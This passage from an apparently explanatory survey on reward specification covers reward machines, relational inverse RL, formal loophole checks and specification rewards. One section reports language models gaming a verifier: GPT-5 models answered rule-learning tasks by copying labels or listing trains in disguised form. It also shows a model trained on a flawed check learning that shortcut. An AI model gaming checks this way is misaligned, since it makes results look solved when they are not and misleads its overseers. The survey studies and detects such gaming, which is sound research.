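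The permitted language includes both "some blue checkpoint" and "blue checkpoint 4". If every successful run so far went through checkpoint 4, both conditions fit the runs. An agent trained on the narrower condition would keep going to checkpoint 4 and succeeding, so unless it explored, it would produce no run that showed the mistake. The mistake would then appear only on a grid where checkpoint 4 had another colour. Forbidding names would prevent this, but it would also rule out the correct machine for visiting any green checkpoint except number 12.

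ILASP can also learn from runs with incorrect labels. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, use it in a method called Prob-IRM, which they tested on the office tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced. The agent has an imperfect sensor for each event, such as reaching the coffee machine. Even a good sensor can be unreliable about rare events. If the agent is at the coffee machine in 1% of steps and the sensor is right 99% of the time, a positive reading is correct with probability

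(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

Prob-IRM uses these probabilities to generate possible versions of each run. If a step has a 0.9 probability of "coffee", about nine in ten versions include coffee at that step. Each version becomes an example with a penalty, and ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest score:

score = length of the rules + penalties of the examples that do not fit.

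Suppose a machine of length 10 fails to fit three examples with a penalty of 1 each, while a machine of length 15 fits everything. Their scores are 13 and 15, so ILASP chooses the shorter machine and treats the three examples as noise. This is right if they came from sensor errors. But if they are the only three runs in which the robot stepped on a decoration, the learned reward machine lacks the rule against doing so. Parać and colleagues rebalance the penalties so that successful, failed and unfinished runs count equally as groups. This protects against ignoring failures in general, but ignoring a rare cause of failure can still add less to the score than describing it.

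The method assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether a run succeeded, failed or remained unfinished, which provides a check on the learned machine that the agent's sensors cannot corrupt. The agent trains on the machine's rewards, and when its runs stop matching the machine's predictions, ILASP learns a new machine. Parać and colleagues found that reward shaping helped partly because it draws an agent with a wrong machine towards behaviour that the machine rewards, which tends to produce the examples that contradict the machine. Exploiting a bad rule is useful here because the rule does not decide whether a run succeeded and ILASP can revise it.

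Prob-IRM often performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines when only the first sensor a task needed was noisy, or when both the coffee and mail sensors were noisy in the task that required both. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of a task that required visiting four places in order. When all the sensors for the simple coffee task were noisy, the method worked reliably only if positive readings had at least about a 0.75 probability of being correct. When that probability was 0.5, the experiments did not finish within 24 hours.

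### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's demonstrations and looks for a reward under which the expert's actions are best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (Munzer, Piot and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first such method for states described by objects and relations.

Their program first learns to score actions so that the expert's choice usually gets the highest score. It then treats the score q(s, a) as the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. The reward for a single step is what remains after subtracting the discounted value of the next state s′:

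R(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ × (the average over s′ of the highest score available in s′).

If γ is 0.9 and waiting in a finished state has a score of 10, the program recovers a reward of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 for waiting. If the last move before finishing has a score of 9, its reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The program then uses reward shaping to make the rewards easier to describe without changing the best actions. Finally, it fits a small decision tree to the rewards, with a question about objects and relations at each branch.

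The experiments used two tasks in the blocks world, stacking all the blocks in one tower and putting them all on the floor. For the second task, the program usually learned one of two rewards. One was high when the number of clear blocks (blocks with nothing on top) equalled the number of blocks in the demonstrations. The other was high when no block was on another. With four blocks, both rewards are high in the same states, so every demonstration fits both.

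With six blocks, the two rules reward different outcomes. Four clear blocks are then the tops of four towers, with two blocks still resting on others, so an agent trained on the first reward could stop with the task unfinished. Neither rule refers to a particular block, so renaming the blocks would not distinguish them. Munzer and colleagues solved the problem by mixing demonstrations with four and five blocks, which only the second rule fits. Rewards learned this way transferred to 15 blocks. When the researchers limited the tree to two levels of questions, the best actions under the learned reward were also best for the expert in more than 98% of the states they tested.

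Learning a reward also helped when the researchers changed the world by making one block immovable, so that a tower could only be built on top of it. An agent that kept learning from the recovered reward found a good policy again, while a program that only imitated the expert's actions did not. This is the usual argument for learning the goal instead of the behaviour. But if the learned reward includes a coincidence from the examples, that coincidence also gains influence, because the agent will look for new ways to bring it about.

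### Language models that listed the trains

In the experiments above, a search program wrote the rules in a restricted language. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used train tasks to test what language models do without that restriction. They were interested in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's answer and rewards the model if the answer passes.

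The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark for testing and training introduced in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). For each task, a generator chooses a hidden rule, creates trains at random and uses the rule to label them until it has equal numbers of eastbound and westbound trains. The model receives the trains' descriptions and labels and must write the shortest rule that separates the two groups. The 20 difficulty levels range from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five. The levels are divided into basic, easy, medium and hard, with 250 test tasks in each group.

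Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the checker does not compare the model's rule with the hidden one. It runs the rule on the trains instead. If B stands for the background facts, H for the model's rule, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the positive and negative examples, the answer passes when

∀q ∈ E⁺ (B ∪ H ⊨ q) ∧ ∀q ∈ E⁻ (B ∪ H ⊭ q),

where ⊨ means "implies". This reward is itself a relational logical reward, a "for all" statement about labelled trains, and the program evaluates it without error. But it covers only the trains in the prompt, and the prompt includes their labels.

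GPT-5 mini answered one task by copying the labels: eastbound(train0), eastbound(train1), and so on up to eastbound(train9). GPT-5 did this less obviously on another task, writing a rule about any train T with the conditions "T has car0_1, or …, or T has car10_1". Each car belongs to only one train, so the rule still just lists the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal their exploits as well as find them. But GPT-5 could also have written its answer this way simply because the prompt asks for a rule of that form.

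The method's published test code, by lukashelff, includes a third trick, "a train is eastbound if it is not westbound". This rule also passes the plain check, because the westbound labels are available when it runs.

Ordinary mode declarations would have excluded all three answers, because they can forbid names of trains and cars and leave "westbound" out of the predicates allowed in a condition. The preference for short rules would have helped only in larger tasks. With 32 trains, a list of trains needs 16 entries, which is usually longer than the hidden rule. With two trains, it needs one entry, which is shorter than any rule about colours. The prompt specified a short rule, but the check described in *SLR* does not score length.

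### Checking the answer after renaming

Helff and colleagues detect these shortcuts by checking the same answer twice. The first check uses the original task. For the second, a program renames every train and car but keeps their colours, lengths and other attributes. In their example, has_car(train0, car0) becomes has_car(t1, c1), and the car stays red. An answer that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a shortcut.

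"A train is eastbound if it has a red car" passes both checks, since renaming objects does not change the truth value of a formula that names none. The answer "eastbound(train0)" fails the second check because it does not imply that t1 is eastbound, and the answer about cars fails for the same reason. "Eastbound if not westbound" names no object, so renaming alone would not make it fail. According to the comments in the test code, it fails because the second check leaves "westbound" undefined, so the rule classifies every train as eastbound.

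The table gives the number of shortcuts in each group of 250 tasks. Its last column is the share of hard tasks that the model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 | 23% |
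| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The paper's text gives 84 shortcuts for GPT-5 mini at high effort, but the counts in its table add up to 83. Eight other models had no shortcuts: three Ministral models, the chat version of GPT-5, GPT-4.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Helff and colleagues classify all eight as trained without RLVR, though for OpenAI's models this is a presumption.

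The plain check would have passed 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers to hard tasks, compared with about 50% of GPT-5's. This would have made the smallest model in the family look like the best at difficult reasoning, when its rules actually worked on 3% of those tasks.

Shortcuts were much more common on difficult tasks, with 459 of the 500 in the medium and hard groups. Helff and colleagues interpret them as a fallback for when finding a real rule becomes too difficult. However, GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the 500, so the overall pattern depends heavily on one model. RLVR did not always lead to shortcuts in these results, since Olmo-3 7B and 32B were trained with it and took none. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR than Olmo-3 32B, took 13. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of RLVR because the two models otherwise had the same training set-up.

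### Newer models

An undated leaderboard from the same project, *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, covers 56 combinations of model and effort, including some newer models. GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, while OpenAI's older o3 Mini took 140. Gemini 3 Flash also solved 80.8% of the tasks properly, close to GPT-5's 81.8%, so a model can do well on this benchmark without listing trains.

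The leaderboard also weakens the claim that more reasoning effort leads to more shortcuts. That was true of GPT-5 mini, but other models took the most shortcuts at medium effort.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |

More effort gives a model more time to find either a shortcut or the real rule. Every entry with more than 13 shortcuts is an OpenAI model, including the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. This suggests that the details of a company's training matter more than whether it uses RLVR. The leaderboard can't show which details matter, because it includes only finished models.

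### Training with and without renaming

To find out whether the reward itself can cause the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3 7B on the train tasks, starting from a version that had not yet been through RLVR. They rewarded one copy using the plain check and the other using the check with renamed objects, and kept everything else the same. Each run lasted about 500 steps. They measured both rewards, each with a maximum of 10, throughout both runs.

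In the run with the plain check, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The plain reward then kept rising while the reward after renaming levelled off, and the gap was about 3.5 points by the end. In the run that used renamed objects for the reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

This experiment measures gaming directly, with the plain check as the proxy reward and the renamed check as a closer approximation to the true reward. It is also strong evidence that relational structure can block a particular kind of gaming, because the two rewards differed only in whether an answer could depend on the names of objects. Under the renamed check, listing the trains earned nothing, so training did not reinforce it. The released Olmo-3 7B took no shortcuts after its ordinary RLVR training, but a copy trained on these tasks with the plain check learned to take them, which also suggests that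 the plain check encouraged gaming. The experiment covered only one model size, one kind of task and one run per reward, so the size of the effect in other settings is unknown.

Models do not always exploit a flawed reward more as training continues. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing tests. One group had about three tests per task, which some wrong programs passed, and the other had about 105. The models trained for 400 steps on 250 tasks, with five pairs of runs for the main model. In the main model's runs with the weaker tests, about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests had real bugs, while the rest reflected problems with the tests. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the two groups ended within 0.2 percentage points of each other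 on new tasks.

The type of loophole may explain the difference. Copying the labels works on every training task, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on the next. A buggy program that passes three tests usually helps only with its own task. In the largest group of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the models had already made the same kinds of mistakes before training. The models were also smaller than Olmo-3 7B, so size could explain part of the difference.

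### What still passes after renaming

In the table of four trains, "it has a red car" and "it has a car with a railing" both fit. If the hidden rule is about colour, the railing rule fits only by coincidence, but it still passes both checks. Renaming changes names such as train0 and car0 but not "railing". Any rule made only of attributes and relations gives the same result before and after renaming, so the test cannot expose a coincidental attribute. Some of the tasks counted as solved may therefore have rules that would fail on new trains.

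SLR-Bench reduces this problem at the five lowest levels by making each westbound train a near copy of an eastbound one and changing only the facts that matter to the hidden rule. In one two-train task, the hidden rule is "it has a long car", and the trains differ in the length of their cars. From the sixth level on, the generator creates trains independently. The sixth level has only six trains per task, so a short rule can fit them by chance. At the highest level, any single rule is very unlikely to fit all 32 trains by chance, but a language with five conditions and the word "or" contains an enormous number of rules.

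A model could even list trains without naming them. Suppose one eastbound train is the only train with a short red car in front of a long blue one, and another is the only train with three green cars. The rule "It has a short red car in front of a long blue one, or it has three green cars" lists those two trains by description, so renaming them does not affect it. Such answers are longer than a list of names, and the model has to find a unique description for each train, which may be why Helff and colleagues do not report any. A model under enough pressure from the renamed check might still learn to write them, especially on tasks where the hidden rule is harder to find than the descriptions.

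The new names also need to be unpredictable. In the leaderboard's example, train0 becomes iso_t0. If training always used that pattern, the answer "eastbound(train0), eastbound(iso_t0)" would pass both checks. A model is unlikely to find this answer, since it never receives the new names, but random names would rule it out.

A stronger check would run the model's rule on trains that were not in the prompt. The generator has the hidden rule, so it can produce as many new trains as needed and label them correctly. A rule about railings would fail on a train with a fully walled red car, and a list of descriptions would fail on almost any new set. Mixing four and five blocks worked for Munzer and colleagues for the same reason. The kitchen example has no hidden rule to supply the labels, so the owner would have to label some evenings when the cups are on the shelves and the lights are on.

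## Finding loopholes before training

The main tools for checking a formula before training come from circuit and software design, where discovering a faulty specification late is also expensive. Some checks need only the formula, while others also need a model of the environment or a separate statement of something the author wants, such as "no cup is broken".

### What each check takes in and returns

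A satisfiability check takes a formula and any background facts, such as "nothing is in two places at once", and either returns an example that makes the formula true or reports that none exists. If none exists, the agent can never earn the reward. Suppose someone wanted a car to pass point A and later reach point G, as in the first parking task, but wrote F(p ∧ q) instead of F(p ∧ X F q). The car would then have to be at both points at the same moment. The formula is satisfiable if we ignore what p and q represent. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over numbers and other kinds of data can be true, shows that the car cannot be at both points at once. Each letter represents a circle of radius 0.03, and the centres are 0.43 apart, so the circles do not overlap.

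Running the same check on the formula's negation finds the opposite fault, a formula that is true in every state. If no example makes the negation true, the agent earns its reward whatever it does.

For the specification "every cup is on a shelf", a solver may return a kitchen without cups, since that is one of the smallest examples that satisfy it. Anyone who looked at the example would then find the loophole by luck. But the solver could just as well return a kitchen with two cups on a shelf, which would not show that a kitchen without cups also satisfies the specification.

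Vacuity detection tests whether each part of a formula makes a difference. Given a situation in which the formula is true, it replaces one part with "false" (or with "true", if the part stands under a negation or before an arrow) and evaluates the formula again. If the formula is still true, that part made no difference. For example, replacing "there is a shelf that x is on" with "false" turns the cup formula into "there are no cups". This is true in an empty kitchen, so the check warns that the shelves made no difference. If the robot has shelved one cup and smashed forty-nine, the altered formula is false because one cup remains, so the check gives no warning.

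A model checker also accounts for what the agent can do. Its inputs are a model of the environment, which lists the states and the possible results of each action, and a requirement such as "whenever the robot earns the reward, no cup is broken". It explores all the model's runs and either confirms that the requirement holds or returns a run that violates it. If the model lets the robot push cups off the table, the model checker returns a run in which the robot does so and collects the reward.

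The number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. If each cup can be on the table, on the shelf, in the rubbish or broken, two cups have 16 arrangements and fifty have 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. Relational structure can reduce this number. When the formula, the requirement and the model name no particular cup and treat all cups alike, only the number of cups in each condition matters. Fifty cups then have 23,426 combinations, which a computer can explore easily. A designer can also check a kitchen with two or three cups, where many loopholes already appear. Some loopholes appear only with more cups. For example, if the owner doesn't want stacks of more than three cups, a model with three cups can't reveal a loophole that produces such a stack.

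An SMT search for counterexamples takes in the formula φ and a second description ψ, and looks for a state that satisfies

φ ∧ ¬ψ.

The search returns either a value for every variable or a proof that φ implies ψ. It needs no model of the robot's actions and can cover infinitely many positions at once, but it may return states that no robot could reach.

| Check | Takes in | Returns | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
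| Satisfiability | Formula and background facts | An example that makes the formula true, or a report that none exists | Unwanted examples other than the one it returns |
| Vacuity detection | Formula and a situation where it is true | Parts that made no difference | Loopholes in which every part matters |
| Model checking | Formula, requirement and model of the environment | A run that earns the reward but violates the requirement, or a confirmation | Anything absent from the model or the requirement |
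| SMT search | Formula and second description | A state that meets the first but not the second, or a proof that none exists | Anything absent from the second description, and whether the agent can reach the state |

### A robot that carries nothing

The warehouse robot that Olivieri and colleagues use as an illustration shows how an SMT search works. The first part of the robot's task is to pick up a box at the point (xₒ, yₒ), and the formula for this part is

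(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ w < 10.

The weight w is 0 when the robot carries nothing, so an empty-handed robot meets the condition w < 10.

A robot that has picked up a box must be carrying something, so one possible second description is w > 0. With xₒ = 2, yₒ = 3 and r = 0.5, the solver looks for values that satisfy

(x − 2)² + (y − 3)² < 0.25 ∧ i = "H123" ∧ w < 10 ∧ ¬(w > 0).

One answer is x = 2, y = 3, i = "H123" and w = 0. Here the robot is standing where the box should be, with the right identifier, but it is holding nothing.

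Whether a robot could get into this state depends on the identifier, and the paper does not say what i is when the robot carries nothing. If i names the last box that the robot scanned, the robot can drive up to the box, scan it and leave it there. If i keeps its value after the robot puts a box down, the robot can lift the box once and drop it again. But if i changes to "none" whenever w is 0, the state is impossible. A designer can give the solver this rule as a background fact:

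w = 0 → i = "none".

The identifier would then have to be both "H123" and "none", so the solver reports that no counterexample exists. Whether the formula is safe or faulty therefore depends on a convention that isn't written in it.

Olivieri and colleagues do not report this flaw, which is inferred from the definitions. They also describe the condition as reaching the box's position, identifying the box and checking its weight. On that narrower reading, the robot does not have to be carrying anything yet.

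If the robot should be carrying the box, the fix is to write 0 < w < 10. This could still fail on a real robot, because a scale might show 0.01 when the gripper is empty. A minimum such as 0.1 would allow for that error, as long as the right box weighs more.

The search is possible because the solver has the full definition. If separate code computed a predicate such as picked_up(H123), the solver would have only the predicate's name and could not find the mistake about empty hands. The search also needed someone to write w > 0. Without that requirement, the solver could confirm only that the formula is satisfiable, perhaps by giving the example of a robot carrying a box of weight 5.

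An author who thinks of w > 0 could have put it in the reward without running the search. The search is more useful when the author has a long list of requirements and does not know which ones the formula already guarantees. The parking formula implies that the car is within 0.1 of the centre of the space, so that requirement does not need to be added. The formula does not imply that the car has stopped, but the search can reveal this only if that requirement is on the list.

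### Where the checks stop working

For some kinds of formula, no program can always determine whether an example exists. A program can do so for formulas about sums and products of real numbers, even with quantifiers, because a known procedure converts any such formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers. Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable, because the points where sine is 0 can encode the whole numbers, and no program can settle every question about sums and products of whole numbers. The parking formula contains sin θ and cos θ, but a designer can avoid the difficulty by replacing them with variables s and c and adding the condition s² + c² = 1.

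The full logic that Olivieri and colleagues started from is undecidable, but if the underlying theory is decidable, an existing procedure will eventually find an example if there is one. In a search for loopholes, that example is a loophole that violates the second description. If there is none, the procedure may run forever, so a designer whose search has run for a week without result cannot tell whether the formula is safe or the search needs more time.

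A model checker reports false loopholes if its model of the environment lets the robot walk through walls, and it can miss real ones if the model leaves something out. Designers would probably not have thought to include the physics glitch that let the hide-and-seek agents push a ramp out through a wall. A simulator contains its own glitches, but it is usually too large for a model checker to explore completely, so designers check a simplified model that may omit those glitches.

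Neural predicates are harder still. Many networks consist of units that output the larger of their input and 0. A solver can treat each unit as two cases, so 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Networks for images have far more units. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but large networks remain difficult. Even with unlimited computing power, the search would need a second description of "the cup is on the shelf" in terms of pixels, and networks are generally used because nobody can write such a description. Solvers can answer narrower questions, such as whether slightly brightening a particular photograph could change the network's answer.

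A designer can also leave out the network and treat "on" as an undefined name. The solver's proofs then hold whatever "on" means, even if the network has learned to accept cups that lean against the shelf, so they don't protect against that mistake.

Some loopholes will therefore appear only during training. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six detectors that monitor training episodes. The detector for specification gaming compares the proxy reward with a measure of the true objective and flags episodes where their usual ratio changes. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct, and they caught 81.7% of the hacking. This approach needs no model of the environment, but the comparison still requires a second description of the goal, since someone has to define the true objective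 for each task.

### How well people read and write the formulas

The participants in the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues were right only 45% of the time, even though they had practised with feedback and earned 67 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed payment. Each judged 30 cases chosen at random from 60. Accuracy varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

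Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested people who had studied or used linear temporal logic. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions and answered each other's, which provided material for three later rounds. In those rounds, participants judged whether a formula was true of a given sequence of states, translated formulas into English, and translated English sentences into formulas. The questions in the second and third rounds were about a panel with three coloured lights. In the fourth, students thought aloud while they answered questions about a locomotive's engine, door and headlight.

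The table gives the share of wrong answers. The figures for judging a sequence come from adding up the misconceptions that the researchers counted.

| Participants | Judging a sequence | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 14% | 24% | 47% |

Writing a formula, which reward designers have to do, was the hardest task. The most common mistake was leaving out "always". Suppose an owner wants "always, if a cup breaks, the robot stops". Without "always", the formula applies only to the first step, so the robot loses no reward by ignoring a cup that breaks later. In the second round, 47 of the 285 formulas that students wrote had this kind of mistake.

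Some participants added an operator that did not belong. A common example was G(Red) U ¬Red, where G means "always" and U means "until". Under the usual definition of "until", the second condition can be true at the first step, and then the first condition never has to hold. The formula is therefore true exactly when the light is off at the start. Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable, but it can be satisfied, so a satisfiability check would not catch the mistake. Vacuity detection would, because replacing G(Red) with "false" never changes whether the formula is true.

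People made the fewest mistakes when they judged a single sequence. The comparison is rough, because those questions had two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time. Siu and colleagues' participants also had a harder task, since they had to consider every plan a specification allowed. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about single sequences, people were right significantly more often than wrong in every case except one round's questions about sequences that did not fit the formula.

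Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside a specification, or asking them to choose the valid specification from several. They tested neither idea. A solver or model checker could supply the examples, so the owner would only have to decide whether a particular kitchen was acceptable.

### Specifications that are provable but empty

A proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification allows almost anything. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SpecRL*, where they trained language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification has "requires" clauses about a program's input and "ensures" clauses about its output, and the verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies them. Every program satisfies "ensures true", which permits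 any output, and also "requires false", which permits no input, just as a kitchen without cups satisfies the cup formula.

The models earned a reward in four parts:

- 0.05 for an answer from which Dafny code could be extracted;
- 0.15 if the code compiled;
- 0.30 if the verifier proved that the program met the specification;
- up to 0.50 for rejecting incorrect outputs.

Under these rules alone, "ensures true" would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues gave trivial specifications a reward of 0 because models might otherwise learn to prefer them. They also gave 0 to answers that changed the program or told the verifier to assume something without proof. Their experiments removed other parts of the reward but not the penalty for trivial specifications, so they do not show how often models would have exploited this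 loophole.

The researchers produced incorrect outputs by running each program on several inputs and having a language model change the results. One program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it returns 5, and the altered outputs were 14, 100 and 3. For the empty list, the altered output was 99. A specification that requires only that "for a non-empty list, the result is at least as large as every element" rejects 3 but allows 14, 100 and 99. Adding "and the result is in the list" also excludes 14 and 100. The 99 still passes because neither condition applies to an empty list.

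The reward needed both the proof and the incorrect outputs. With the full reward, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote provable specifications 4.4% of the time, and its specifications rejected 22.2% of the incorrect outputs on average. Without the reward for rejecting outputs, the rejection rate fell to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but the share of provable specifications fell below the model's 1.7% before reinforcement learning. The verifier prevents specifications from rejecting many wrong outputs by also rejecting right ones.

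The second description can itself be too weak. In one example, a program searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The dataset's reference specification requires that a match exist if the program reports one. It does not cover a program that overlooks a match, so it rejected only two of eight incorrect outputs. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained another model with a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. That model added a condition about the first item in the list, and its specification rejected five of the eight. This specification was already stronger than the reference, so it earned the full reward, and covering the other items would not have increased it.

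A designer could test a household reward the same way, by collecting examples of bad kitchens and counting how many the formula rejects. Huang and colleagues could get correct outputs by running the program. Their method measures how closely a specification fits that program, whether or not the program does what anyone wanted. But no program defines a tidy kitchen, so the owner would have to label the examples.

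### Theorems in an easier form than intended

Mathematicians have the same problem with proof assistants, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a proof assistant checks the proof against the statement as encoded, which does not establish that the encoding matches the original question.

Problem 124 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős is a documented case. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved it in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who created the collection's website, confirmed that this was a correct proof of a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Bloom wrote that the proof appeared to have no bearing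 on the harder version in the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem followed from a known result.

Aristotle correctly proved the statement that people had given it. Comparing the formal statement with the website's text would not have revealed the missing hypothesis, because the text lacked it too. Only the earlier paper, which gave a second description of the problem, showed that there was a harder question.

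The formal statement came from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a project led by Google DeepMind researchers that has collected 7,559 statements in Lean. Contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful ones. In 252 of these (87%), the original text was accurate and explicit, and the mistake arose in the translation into Lean. The other mistakes came from unstated conventions or errors in the original text.

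One of the translation errors concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The definition required an odd coefficient for every power of x, including powers above the polynomial's degree. Those coefficients are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. The correction restricted the quantifier to powers up to the degree. The mistake is much like including the wrong objects in an object list, and a satisfiability check on the definition could have found it.

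Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, but an audit of 100 statements still found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had slightly different meanings but were at least as hard to prove as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended, so a proof of them might not establish the real claim. If rewards had the same mix of errors, most mistakes would make an agent's task harder or impossible, and a minority would be exploitable.

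The project also asks contributors to test their definitions with small facts that should follow from them. These tests and other basic facts about the definitions make up 36% of the collection. For a household reward, similar tests might be "a kitchen with one cup on the floor is not tidy" and "breaking a cup does not make a kitchen tidier". The second test would have exposed the flaw in the cup formula.

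Another check is to have AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, does this regularly across the collection, and people inspect its successes, most of which reveal a faulty statement. In a draft of Erdős's problem 918, for example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution because the draft set a quantity equal to a certain value, where an earlier paper had used "at most". The first AI proof of problem 728 settled only one reading of a vague question. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728 (2026)* reports that it was unclear at the time whether Erdős had meant that reading, and that AI later resolved the problem fully.

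A designer can attack a reward in the same way by running a strong planner in a simulator and inspecting the plans that earn it. The designer does not need to specify in advance that cups must stay intact, because a plan that breaks them is easy to recognise as bad. But a planner usually returns only its highest-rated plan. If shelving the cups is quicker in the simulator than breaking them, the designer will miss the loophole, and an agent could later exploit it where a higher shelf makes breaking the cups quicker.

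## Whether relational rewards are gamed less

A search for loopholes shows what an agent could exploit, but not how often agents exploit it. None of the studies covered here trains agents on a relational and a non-relational reward for the same task and compares how often they game each. The closest studies compare two ways of writing a reward, or an agent before and after its reward was repaired, and each study's results have more than one possible explanation.

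### Asking for relations first

*OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to write rewards for four Atari games. The model received a short description of each game and the code that defines the game's objects, except those related to the score. In the full method, it first wrote small functions for relations and events, such as whether two objects collide. It then wrote a reward function that could use them, and rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1. For comparison, the model also wrote a reward for each game from a single prompt that did not mention relations.

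The researchers trained agents on each reward for 10 million frames, with three runs per reward. They then measured the game's own score, which these agents had never received.

| Game | Trained on the game score | Relations first | Written directly | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 | 20,182 |
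| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 | −4,336 |

Asking for relations first gave a higher average score in every game. Kaufmann and colleagues write that the two rewards did equally well in Pong and Skiing, but their figures show a 32-point gap in Pong.

However, the experiment compares two prompts, not relational rewards with other rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the directly written rewards may contain relations. The one for Pong relates the ball's position to the paddles, adding a point when the ball is to the left of the opponent's paddle and subtracting one when the ball is to the right of the agent's paddle.

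Kaufmann and colleagues trace the score of 0 in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, to code that fails to identify the chicken the agent controls. The printed code seems to contain another mistake. It treats y = 0 as the top of the screen, so y falls as the chicken climbs, yet it rewards a rising y and penalises a falling one. If so, the agent lost reward by moving towards its goal. Such mistakes can occur in any reward. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote only one reward for each game and prompt, which all three training runs used, and a second attempt at writing it might have had no mistake.

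The direct method also skipped the rescaling step. This probably matters less than it seems, because the printed direct rewards for Freeway, Pong and Seaquest already stay within or close to the same range. In Seaquest, a difference in the predicates may matter more. The direct reward uses a ready-made function to detect contact. The function is described as testing whether two objects overlap, but it tests only whether one corner of the first object lies inside the second, so it misses many contacts. The relations-first reward uses a newly written test that compares the objects' whole outlines.

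A program read the object data from the game's memory without error, so none of these rewards could fail because a camera missed something. The game score is also an imperfect measure of the true goal. In the GRAIL experiments, the Seaquest agent with the highest return never completed the rescue.

An agent can score well in a game even if its reward has a loophole. The relations-first reward for Freeway gives up to 0.1 at every step for the chicken's height on the screen, and 1 for reaching the top. A chicken that climbs steadily and crosses in T steps earns an average of about 0.05 + 1/T per step, while one that waits just below the top could earn nearly 0.1 per step. Waiting therefore earns more if a crossing takes more than 20 steps and the chicken can find a safe place to wait. The trained agents still crossed about 32 times per game.

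In Skiing, the relations-first agents learned to earn more of the generated reward but ended with a lower game score than random play. One possible explanation is that the code's test for passing a gate checks only whether the skier is horizontally between the two flags, however far away they are. The reward function has no memory, so a skier who stopped in line with a gate could pass this test at every step. This is uncertain because Kaufmann and colleagues do not report what the skiers did, and agents trained on the game score also did worse than random play.

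### Stopping between the flags

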